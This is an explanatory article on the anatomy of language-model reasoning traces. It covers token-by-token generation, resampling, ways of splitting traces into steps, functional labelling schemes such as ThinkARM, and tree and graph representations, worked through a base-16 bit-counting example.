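# Anatomy of reasoning traces: what the sentences and steps of a model's written reasoning do

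## What is a reasoning trace, and what are its steps?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between reading a problem and giving its final answer. It looks like scratch work. The model restates the problem, picks a method, does some arithmetic, expresses doubt about the result, and tries again. A reasoning model is one trained to write such text at length before answering, and on hard problems the text can run to thousands of words. Writing it tends to improve the answers, especially in mathematics. It is also the most readable record of how a model got to an answer, so developers and outside testers search it for mistakes and signs of misbehaviour.

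Models learn to write reasoning traces during training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their working, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. In mathematics, this usually means that the model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever text ended in a correct answer. Smaller models often learn through distillation, in which their makers train them on traces written by a larger reasoning model.

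### One token at a time

A model writes its trace in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token it knows, a random draw picks one, and that token joins the text the model reads before computing the next set of probabilities. Every token therefore depends on the problem and on all the tokens before it. For a problem $x$ and a trace of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole text is a product:

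$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model cannot erase what it has written, so it can correct a wrong number only by writing more text that overrides it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare this to improvised speech, where remarks can depend only on earlier ones. This constraint helps explain much of the "Wait" and "Hmm" in traces.

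Because of the random draw, a model usually writes a different trace each time it attempts the same problem, and sometimes reaches a different answer. Two settings control how random the draw is. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a temperature of 0.6, which tilts the odds towards likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of the ten, they kept one trace that reached a correct answer and one that reached a wrong answer. Each trace is only one draw from a very large set of texts the model could have written for that problem.

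Lee and colleagues generated one trace per model and problem at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Collecting traces this way takes little compute and is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much a model's traces for the same problem could vary.

### A trace from start to finish

In one of the traces Bogdan and colleagues collected, the model answers the question of how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Four bits are enough to write any base-16 digit. The model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1. The transcript numbers its sentences from 0.

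By sentence 8 the model has a quick answer of 20 bits, from five digits at four bits each. It considers whether that method always holds and decides that it does. In sentence 12 it writes that a leading zero might affect the count. This is why 20 is wrong, but the model does not follow it up. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from there. The result, 419,430, lies between 2<sup>18</sup> (262,144) and 2<sup>19</sup> (524,288), so the number needs 19 bits, which the model writes down in sentence 41.

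The trace now contains two answers, 20 bits and 19 bits. The model writes that they conflict and that it may have made a mistake, then redoes the conversion line by line and again gets 419,430 and 19 bits. Sentence 66 contains the explanation that leading zeros do not count. The digit 6 is 0110 in four binary places, so the zero at the front of the number does not add to its length. Two sentences later the model returns to 5 × 4 = 20, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. Bogdan and colleagues end the transcript at sentence 73 because from then on every continuation they sampled ended in the right answer, although the text still sounds undecided.

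Sentence 13 shifted the final answer more than any other sentence in the trace, and the model could easily have written something else there. Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that it produced at the same point. Two of them, one proposing to convert the number to decimal and the other to convert it step by step, led to the correct answer. The other three led to wrong answers, even though one of them starts by writing the first digit as 0110, which shows the leading zero that solves the puzzle.

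This kind of rerun is the field's basic method. The experimenter cuts the trace at some point, gives the model the problem and everything up to the cut, and lets it write the rest. Each continuation is called a rollout, and producing many from the same point is called resampling. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a probability distribution over texts and draws 50 rollouts at every step. The share of rollouts that reach a given answer estimates the probability of that answer from that step. With 50 rollouts, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring steps are mostly noise.

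To measure how much a step changes the probabilities of the possible answers, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a single number for how much two distributions differ. It is defined as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$, which is the average, weighted by $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each answer $a$. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they become more different. For example, it is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms) when $P$ gives two answers 50% each and $Q$ gives them 90% and 10%.

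### Where one step ends and the next begins

All of this assumes that a trace can be divided into steps, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as one. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research, and then adopts the most common one.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the literature starts a new step wherever the model leaves a blank line. This rule takes almost no computation and always gives the same result, but it depends entirely on how a model lays out its text and fails for a model that uses single line breaks. It can also split mathematics badly. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which the model puts blank lines around its equations, so one "step" announces the expression for the second term and the next "step" is the expression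 itself, and neither gives a judge much to assess. *Reasoning Jury* addresses this by splitting only where the blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so that a line ending in a colon stays with its equation.

Bogdan and colleagues split traces into sentences. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. In the base-16 trace, however, this method counts "Hmm, let's see" as a full step and separates the words introducing the sum (sentence 18) from the sum itself (sentence 19), much as splitting at blank lines does.

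Even a single sentence can have two functions. Lee and colleagues split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into two clauses because the first half calculates and the second half plans a check. Splitting this way picks out short steps that larger units would hide, but someone has to decide when two clauses differ in function. For the 31 traces annotated by hand, one author did all the splitting and the annotators labeled the resulting segments. The high agreement they report therefore applies to the labels, and doesn't show whether two people would split the traces in the same places.

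Other researchers split traces at words that signal a turn. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, cut at markers such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", then merge any piece under 100 characters with its neighbour. On one distilled model, their cuts agreed with those of GPT-5 Mini 91.5% of the time, and 86.7% of traces stayed within a 10% tolerance for misplaced boundaries. The method depends on its word list, so it misses changes of direction that none of the listed words mark. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits at blank lines first, then splits long paragraphs at sentence boundaries next to marker words, and joins pieces under 12 words to the previous step.

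The remaining option is to have a second language model, called a judge model, split the trace by meaning. Xiong and colleagues told theirs to give each piece one purpose and to start a new piece when the purpose shifts, for instance from solving to verifying. This method comes closest to what a person would mean by a step. But running a second model adds expense, and the judge can make errors and may alter the text while copying it. Xiong and colleagues asked for eight segmentations of each solution and discarded any that didn't reproduce the original exactly.

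The choice makes a large difference to the count. The first 74 sentences of the base-16 trace become 11 steps if one cuts only before "Wait", "But wait" and "Alternatively". One of those 11 runs from sentence 13 to sentence 41 and swallows the new plan, the whole decimal conversion and the answer of 19. Three others are single sentences. Published averages vary just as widely, though differences between the problems account for part of that. (MATH and its subset MATH500 are collections of competition problems; AIME is a harder American contest.)

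| Where the study cuts | Study | Model and problems | Steps per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ten MATH problems | 144.2 |
| Double line break | Belkhiter and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MATH500 | 94.8 |
| Double line break | Belkhiter and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 469.3 |
| Double line break | Belkhiter and colleagues | QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 117.3 |
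| Clause, by judge model | Lee and colleagues | QwQ-32B, AIME | 455.6 |
| Blank lines and marker words, short pieces merged | *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | QwQ and Qwen3, mathematics | often 50–70 |

Papers tend to call the pieces between blank lines paragraphs, which is misleading for reasoning models because they leave so many blank lines that the pieces are roughly as long as sentences. Belkhiter and colleagues' pieces average between 28 and 46 tokens, depending on the model and the problems, and Bogdan and colleagues' sentences average about 29. Both differ more from the steps produced by methods that merge pieces into longer units. Xiong and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind in ordinary models with short solutions. Splitting at blank lines gave an average of 9.6 steps, compared with 6.0 after they trained the model to mark its own steps. Those counts come from different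 texts, written by two versions of the model, but the texts were of similar length.

Dividing a trace into smaller steps also takes more compute to analyze, which affects what gets studied. At 50 rollouts per step, a trace of 600 steps needs 30,000 rollouts. With Qwen3's long-reasoning mode on, Du and colleagues saw traces of hundreds to more than a thousand steps. They dropped traces with more than 600 steps, which left 81% of the responses, so their results for that mode exclude the longest traces.

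A finding can also depend on how a trace is divided into steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, averages this over each step, and relates the pattern to accuracy. When steps were split at blank lines, the better traces were smooth from one step to the next but uneven over their whole length. The paper repeats the comparison with two other ways of dividing traces, across nine pairings of model and test. With fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, the whole-trace pattern held in eight pairings, but traces that were smooth from step to step scored exactly the same as jumpy ones in all nine. With steps split at marker words, the step-to-step pattern held in seven pairings, while the whole-trace pattern held in only four and reversed in three. The paper calls the trend stable, but the results look weaker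 than that, since each pattern holds up under only one of the two alternative divisions.

### Which models researchers can study

Most of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The usual ones are DeepSeek-R1, its distilled versions, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3. Belkhiter and colleagues say they kept to such models because many strong closed ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, show a summary instead of the raw trace. A summary differs from the trace in its sentences and length, so its steps are not the trace's steps. Resampling also needs the raw text, because the model has to continue from its own unfinished reasoning.

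Outsiders sometimes get to read the raw traces of a closed model, on the developer's terms. The evaluation group Apollo Research could see the reasoning of a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for two days. It compared the model with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models in the step-level studies are older than these. R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 date from 2025, and Du and colleagues still sampled Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in a paper from the month of Astra's release. The age gap matters because Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, writes shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI prevented written reasoning, Astra could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Astra can therefore do more of its work without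 writing text that can be split into steps, and results from models that write hundreds of steps per problem may not apply well to it.

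## How are steps sorted by what they do?

After splitting a trace into steps, researchers usually label each step by what it does, such as restating the problem, planning, calculating or checking. The labels let them compare traces that share almost no wording and measure how much of a model's text is checking. Researchers use several sets of labels, which divide the same text quite differently.

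### Where the schemes come from

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why two small models improved by such different amounts after the same reinforcement learning. They trained the models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After training, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen's traces contained far more of four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking the problem into smaller targets) and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the starting numbers).

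Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours were responsible by fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 worked games that displayed them and then repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen. Worked games with wrong solutions helped just as much, while placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%. This is good evidence that the four behaviours matter for learning Countdown. The team chose them because they are easy to spot and differ from working straight through a problem, and did not intend them to cover a whole trace.

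To label every step, *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) adds four more categories: problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer and non-productive. On the AIME 2025 problems, the original four behaviours made up only about 11% of the 15-billion-parameter model's steps before reinforcement learning and about 17% after.

Bogdan and colleagues' eight categories cover the whole trace. They adapted these categories from six labels in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues had settled on those labels after reading 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o.

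Another scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld, whose 1985 book is a standard work in mathematics education. He studied hundreds of hours of tape of students thinking aloud over unfamiliar problems, and divided the sessions into episodes called Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. A seventh, Monitor, was added later for remarks like "Let me think". Schoenfeld argued that experts' performance depends less on how much they know than on how they manage what they know. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the seven episodes to DeepSeek-R1's answers to SAT questions. An overlapping team then extended the work to 15 models under the name ThinkARM and added an eighth label, Answer, in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

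The table matches the three main schemes by rough function, with examples from the papers, some of them shortened.

| What the step does | Gandhi and colleagues | Bogdan and colleagues | ThinkARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | – | Problem setup: "I need to find the area of a circle…" | Read: "The question asks us to find the value of x…" |
| Recalls a fact or draws an inference | – | Fact retrieval: "The formula for the area of a circle is…" | Analyze: "According to the Pythagorean theorem…" |
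| Says what comes next | Subgoal setting: "To solve this, we first need to…" | Plan generation: "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | Plan: "Next, we will differentiate both sides…" |
| Works back from the goal | Backward chaining: "To reach the target of 75, we need…" | – | – |
| Calculates | – | Active computation: "Substituting r = 5…" | Implement: "Substituting x = 3 into the equation, we get…" |
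| Floats an idea | – | Part of uncertainty management | Explore: "Maybe we can try substituting different values…" |
| Changes course | Backtracking: "This approach won't work because…" | Uncertainty management: "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." | – |
| Pauses | – | – | Monitor: "Wait." |
| Checks | Verification: "Let's verify this result by…" | Self checking: "Let me verify…" | Verify: "Let me double-check my calculations…" |
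| Pulls results together | – | Result consolidation: "So the area is 25π square cm…" | – |
| Gives the answer | – | Final answer emission: "Therefore, the answer is…" | Answer: "Therefore, the answer is 24." |

### One sentence, several labels

How backtracking is classified depends on the scheme. Gandhi and colleagues count it separately. Bogdan and colleagues include it in uncertainty management, along with expressions of confusion and proposals for other plans, so that category's 14.0% share of sentences is not a rate of backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues had labeled uncertainty and backtracking separately. ThinkARM has no label for backtracking. An annotator using it would probably mark "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" as Verify, since the guidebook lists "Did I make a mistake?" among the cues for that label.

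Different schemes label more ordinary sentences differently too. The remark "Hmm, let's see" appears in both the base-16 trace and a trace about drawing cards. Venhoff and colleagues' judge model labelled it as uncertainty in the card-drawing trace, whereas the ThinkARM guidebook lists both halves of the remark as cues for Monitor. Lee and colleagues, who label traces to draw them as graphs, treat "I should double-check" as planning, while ThinkARM classes it as Verify.

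Papers can define the same label differently. Pardinas and colleagues count a step as backtracking only if the model writes that something failed and then changes direction. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) takes its four labels from Gandhi and colleagues but defines backtracking as returning to an earlier stage to correct a mistake or to explore an alternative, which requires no failure. Pardinas and colleagues also tell their judge to relabel a step as non-productive if its conclusion appears earlier in the trace, even if the step looks like a check. Under that rule, much of the second decimal conversion in the base-16 trace would count as non-productive. Their verification share for the starting model, 5.3%, is therefore low partly because of the rule, and some checking is probably among the 21.4% of steps they label non-productive.

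These choices can change a headline number severalfold. Plan generation accounts for 15.5% of the sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces from the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1. In ThinkARM, Plan takes between 4% and 5% of the tokens of the distilled models on either side of it in size, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The problems and the units differ, but the two schemes come much closer on calculation (32.7% against about 36.5%), so I suspect—

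though without both schemes run on the same traces it stays a suspicion—that the definition of planning explains most of the gap.

### From guidebook to full run

To label reasoning steps at scale, researchers first write a guidebook. For the SAT study, Li and colleagues drafted one from Schoenfeld's theory, and two of them each labelled five R1 responses with it. They rewrote the ambiguous definitions, and three trained annotators then labelled the remaining responses, bringing the total to 38 responses and 3,087 sentences. As a judge model, GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 59.5% of sentences without the guidebook and 67.6% with it. Adding labelled examples raised this only to 68.1%. The same setup scored 80.5% on the 30% of the data set aside for testing, so a single accuracy figure from a set this small deserves some caution.

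In the next stage, people label a gold set of sentences, which is used to grade the judge. For ThinkARM, Li and colleagues had 15 models answer 100 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, which produced 410,991 sentences. They labelled every response to nine of the problems by hand, 7,067 sentences by their count.

They then graded four candidate judges on the gold set. GPT-5 came first with 86.3% accuracy, barely ahead of GPT-4.1 at 86.1%, while two Gemini 2.5 models scored 81% and 83%. Because some matches happen by luck, they also report Cohen's kappa:

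$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. For GPT-5, $p_e$ is about 0.20, which gives a kappa of 0.83. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the full run, GPT-5 received the guidebook, the problem, the earlier sentences with their labels, and a new batch of sentences. It wrote a short reason and one label for each new sentence. Because GPT-5 saw its own earlier labels, a mistake in one batch could affect the labels in the next.

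GPT-5's errors lean in one direction. It marked 225 sentences as Implement that people had marked as Analyze, by far its most common mistake. Overall it used Analyze for 1,115 sentences where people used it for 1,407, and Implement for 2,976 where people used it for 2,666. The full run therefore probably understates analysis and overstates calculation. (These counts come from an error table whose entries add up to 7,799 sentences rather than 7,067. The reported accuracy fits the larger total.)

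### What the labels show

For seven of the ThinkARM entries, the table gives the percentage of tokens under each label and the average response length. The last three rows show models not trained to reason, or a model with its reasoning mode turned off.

| Model | Read | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Monitor | Answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 30.8 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9,250 |
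| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4.2 | 26.9 | 4.2 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 9,897 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 4.2 | 27.8 | 6.4 | 37.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 9,957 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 2.9 | 25.6 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12,931 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 6.9 | 13.0 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 22.7 | 13.0 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 690 |
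| Phi-4 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 64.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1,316 |

DeepSeek-R1 uses about 19% of its tokens for Explore and Verify together, compared with 7% for GPT-4o and under 5% for Phi-4. Li and colleagues describe ordinary models as strongly weighted towards Implement. That description fits Phi-4 well but GPT-4o less well, because GPT-4o's Implement share is only about four percentage points higher than R1's.

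Qwen3-32B allows the most direct comparison because the same model appears with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, it writes 2.7 times as many Implement tokens, 15 times as many Verify tokens and 57 times as many Explore tokens. Most of the extra text is still analysis and calculation because those categories are so large. The shares also depend on the problems. On grade-school questions, more than half of the tokens Qwen3 writes in reasoning mode are in Verify.

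OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini look much like the ordinary models in this data, with Explore below 1%. But Li and colleagues could label only the final responses of these two models, because they couldn't see the reasoning, where exploration is most likely to appear.

Models distilled from R1 have profiles close to its own, even the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and Li and colleagues conclude that distillation can pass on the structure of reasoning as well as answers. But reasoning models that weren't distilled from R1 resemble it at least as closely. The differences from R1 across all eight labels add up to 12 to 14 percentage points for the three distilled models, 11.5 for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode and 10 for Phi-4-Reasoning, which Pardinas and colleagues describe as trained on traces from o3-mini. The distilled models may therefore have picked up a profile common to reasoning models rather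 than one specific to R1.

To see when each kind of step occurs, Li and colleagues divided every response into 25 equal stretches. Read, Analyze, Plan and Explore are most common early on. Implement peaks in the middle. Verify becomes more common towards the end, just before Answer, and Monitor is common at both ends. They call the early, middle and late phases initialization, execution and convergence.

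Each curve shows how one label's tokens are spread over the response, regardless of their total, so a late rise in Verify doesn't mean that most of the end of a trace is checking. Averaging also hides repetition. In the base-16 trace, the model calculates, finds a conflict and calculates again, rather than passing once through three phases. The paper supports the pattern with similar shares of each label across seven areas of mathematics, but those shares don't show the order in which the labels occur.

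Order matters more directly for the loops between exploring and monitoring. Li and colleagues turned each response into a string of labels and looked for short sequences that distinguish one group of texts from another. Their measure is mutual information:

$$I(X;G) = \sum_{x,g} p(x,g) \log \frac{p(x,g)}{p(x)\,p(g)}$$

$X$ records whether a sequence appears anywhere in a text, and $G$ is the group the text belongs to. A value of zero means that the sequence gives no information about the group. Explore followed by Monitor had the highest value both when reasoning traces were compared with the same models' final answers (0.29) and when they were compared with ordinary models' responses (0.25). Monitor followed by Explore ranked close behind. A typical loop between the two would be a tentative idea, a "Hmm", and another tentative idea.

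Length complicates this result because the measure only records whether a pair of labels occurs at least once, and a text of 9,000 tokens has many more chances to contain any given pair than one of 700. Comparing loops per thousand tokens would be fairer. The very low Explore shares of ordinary models suggest that some difference would remain, but its size is unclear.

### Reading function off the wording

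A judge model labels steps from their text alone, so its labels record what a step appears to do, which can differ from what it does. Gandhi and colleagues noticed such a case while training Qwen. Earlier in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it hit the target, without commenting on the failures. A count of verification statements would fall over that period even though the model was still, in effect, testing its answers. Conversely, a model can write that it is checking an answer when the check changes nothing.

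Sentence labels can also hide the purpose of a longer passage. In the SAT study, Li and colleagues labelled paragraphs as well as sentences because a model may plan and calculate in the middle of a check. ThinkARM dropped the paragraph labels to make large comparisons simpler. In its guidebook, Explore applies only to sentences that suggest a tentative idea, such as "Maybe we can try…", and the work that follows is labelled Analyze, Implement or Verify. R1's 9% for Explore therefore covers only the text that proposes tentative ideas, and the share spent pursuing them must be larger. The Verify figure has a similar problem, since recalculating a sum as part of a check can look the same as calculating it the first time.

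"Wait" is the best-known marker of a change of direction, but it is unreliable. The ThinkARM guidebook labels "Wait" alone as Monitor, "Wait, the problem says…" as Read, "Wait, but maybe…" as Explore, and "Wait, we don't know… yet" as Verify. Venhoff and colleagues' judge marked "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", from a riddle about a thing with cities but no houses, as backtracking, though a reader could equally call it the next idea.

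The use of marker words also weakens one argument for the ThinkARM labels. Each label has its own vocabulary, with "maybe" typical of Explore, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels capture real differences in behaviour. But the guidebook gave the judge "Maybe we can try…" as a cue for Explore, so some of the difference in vocabulary comes from the labelling instructions.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on backtracking alone, with instructions that rely heavily on words like "Wait" and "However". The judge and two people examined 60 traces. They agreed fairly well on whether a trace contained any backtracking (kappa 0.71) but poorly on the exact number of backtracking steps (0.23), partly because there is no settled rule for counting them. Four suggested approaches in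 a row could count as four backtracks, one, or none. The judge and the people agreed better on which traces had more backtracking, with a correlation of 0.72 between their counts.

That result is relevant to how other studies count behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini report how many times each behaviour occurred in a trace, which is the harder task. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which uses an extended version of their list, counts each behaviour at most once per response. This loses the number of repeats, but the judge only has to decide whether a behaviour is present, which it does more reliably.

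Judges also make more obvious mistakes. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours and sometimes found ones that weren't there. In their printed riddle example, the labelled version includes sentences about deforestation and a dry riverbed that aren't in the response above it. The judge may have rewritten the text, or the paper may show two different responses.

Most of these schemes were built for mathematics, so some of their categories, such as active computation, have no obvious place in a legal argument. Venhoff and colleagues' six labels apply more widely because they were developed on ten kinds of task, including lateral thinking and causal reasoning. Agreement can also stay fairly high outside mathematics. On whether backtracking occurred, Roytburg and colleagues found a kappa of 0.75 for mathematics, 0.80 for graduate-level science and 0.62 for law-school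 admission questions, though the science and law figures rest on 15 traces each. They also had to define backtracking separately for each subject. Correcting a sign error counts as backtracking in science, but a minor arithmetic correction doesn't count in mathematics, so the definitions alone could produce a difference in backtracking rates between the two subjects.

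## How is a trace mapped as a tree or graph, and does the map show search?

A list of labelled steps shows what each step does and when it comes, but not which earlier steps it builds on. In the base-16 trace, for example, the model remarks that its two answers conflict. The remark comes soon after the answer of 19 bits but depends just as much on the answer of 20 bits, reached more than 30 sentences earlier. Researchers record such links by turning the trace into a tree or a graph. Each node is a step or a result, and an edge joins two nodes when one builds on, checks or replaces the other.

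Nine nodes cover the main line of the base-16 trace:

| Node | Content | Sentence | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The problem: how many bits does 66666 in base 16 have? | – | – |
| A | Five digits at four bits each make 20 bits | 8 | P |
| B | A leading zero might affect the count | 12 | A |
| C | Plan: convert the number to decimal | 13 | P |
| D | The number is 419,430, which needs 19 bits | 41 | C |
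| E | The two answers conflict | soon after 41 | A, D |
| F | A second conversion gives 19 bits again | before 66 | P, E |
| G | Leading zeros do not count | 66 | B |
| H | 5 × 4 = 20 again | 68 | A |

Node E needs two incoming arrows because a conflict requires two answers. Node H is the return to the earlier answer, and its arrow spans 60 sentences. Some of the other arrows are debatable. Sentence 66 resolves the worry from sentence 12, so B points to G here, but the model may have reached sentence 66 from the conflict at E instead.

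### Two kinds of tree

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, which builds a tree from a reasoning trace in five stages. It uses an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, to process the trace's text.

1. DeepSeek-V3 condenses the trace into a short numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. The tool cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cues such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
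3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It also labels how each thought relates to the one before: continuing it, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
5. The tool places the thoughts in a tree, where a node's depth is its step number in the sketch.

If a thought belongs to a later step of the sketch than the latest node, the tool adds it as that node's child. Otherwise, the tool goes back to the most recent node that is one step before the thought in the sketch and starts a new branch there. In the paper's example, the eighth thought covers steps 1 to 3 and the latest node is already at step 3, so the tool returns to the node at step 0 and adds a chain of three new nodes there.

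The rule is easy to apply, but it picks the branching point by depth and recency, not by what the model was actually going back to. If the model returns to an idea from an old branch, the tree may attach it to a newer one. In the base-16 trace, the return to 20 bits would start a new branch with no link to the first time the model reached that answer, and the conflict could have only one parent. The depths also depend entirely on the sketch, which is a summary written by DeepSeek-V3. Even so, the trees can be used to predict whether an answer is right somewhat better than the trace's length can.

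*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the results in a trace from the order in which the model visits them. Each node in the tree is a partial solution, and an edge means that the child's result requires the parent's. A second layer lists the model's route through the tree and labels each move as calculating, verifying or backtracking. The paper calls these moves jumps because the model can go directly between nodes that aren't adjacent.

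They illustrate this with the Game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24. For 3, 11, 11 and 12, a solution is (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed one branch directly to this solution and stopped. Grok 3 Mini Beta took the same branch, then jumped back to check. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same solution after trying other branches, including (11 + 11) + 12/3, which makes 26.

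In this format, the base-16 trace would be a small tree with two branches, one from the problem to 20 bits and the other through 419,430 to 19 bits. The return in sentence 68 would be a jump to the existing 20-bit node, which is closer to what happened than a new branch would be. But the remark about the conflict would not appear in the tree because it isn't a partial solution.

Gemini 2.5 Pro draws these maps in two passes, one for the tree and one for the jumps. On 82 Game of 24 traces, its maps scored about 0.94 for similarity to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These traces are probably easier to map than ordinary ones, because Zeng and colleagues designed the trees first, then had Gemini write reasoning to fit them and corrected the result by hand. On real traces from the MATH-500 problems, people judged Gemini's first map correct for 81% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and 80%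 of QwQ-32B's.

### Graphs with several parents and cycles

ReasoningFlow, from Lee and colleagues, works at the level of sentences and clauses and lets a node have any number of parents. It has eight node types. The main three are reasoning, planning and reflection, and the others are facts, restatements, assumptions, examples and conclusions. Its 14 edge types fall into four groups:

- Five edges show what a step draws on. The most common, *infer*, runs from a premise to its result, and *execute* links a plan to the step that carries it out.
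- Four lead to a new plan. *Verify*, for example, links a result to the plan to check it, and *backtrack* links a plan to its replacement.
- Three record whether a reflection on an earlier step is positive, negative or uncertain.
- *Support* and *attack* show that two statements agree or contradict each other, however far apart they are.

For each node, the annotator looks for the smallest set of earlier nodes that accounts for it. That set is small, averaging between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming edges per node across all the models and tasks. In the base-16 trace, an *attack* edge would run from 20 bits to 19 bits, a *support* edge from the first 19 to the second, and a *restate* edge from sentence 8 to sentence 68.

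All the edges point forwards, since a model can only build on text it has already written, but they often cross. Lee and colleagues estimate that applying the no-crossing rule that linguists use for trees of ordinary prose would remove about 42.6% of the edges.

People can apply this detailed scheme consistently. On the 31 hand-labelled traces, agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for edges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. For edges, the annotators chose one of the 14 types or "no edge" for each of 122,630 pairs of nodes.

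Gemini models then labelled 1,260 traces from five models, and their edges are less reliable. Against the hand-labelled traces, the best model had an F1 score of 0.87 for nodes but only 0.65 for edges. For edges, F1 combines the share of a labeller's edges that are right with the share of true edges it finds. The edge score was higher, at 0.87, on 30 automatic graphs that a person corrected, but people tend to leave plausible labels alone, and Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would give a lower score. The best edge labeller repeatedly failed on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so a model with an edge score of 0.58 labelled those.

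CoT2Graph differs from the other three mainly in how it handles repetition. Banfi and colleagues use a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to compare every step with every later one. A trace of $n$ steps needs up to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 1,891 for a typical trace of 62 steps. For each pair, Llama labels the relation as inference, background, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none, and scores its strength from 0 to 10. The tool then merges steps that repeat each other into a single node, which keeps all their other edges.

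Merging makes cycles possible. Suppose step 3 leads to step 5, step 5 leads to step 7, and step 7 repeats step 3. Once steps 3 and 7 become one node, one edge runs from that node to step 5 and another runs back. In the base-16 trace, sentences 8 and 68 would merge, and a cycle would appear if Llama also found a chain of links from 8 to 68. A cycle therefore means the model returned to an earlier claim after doing further work on it.

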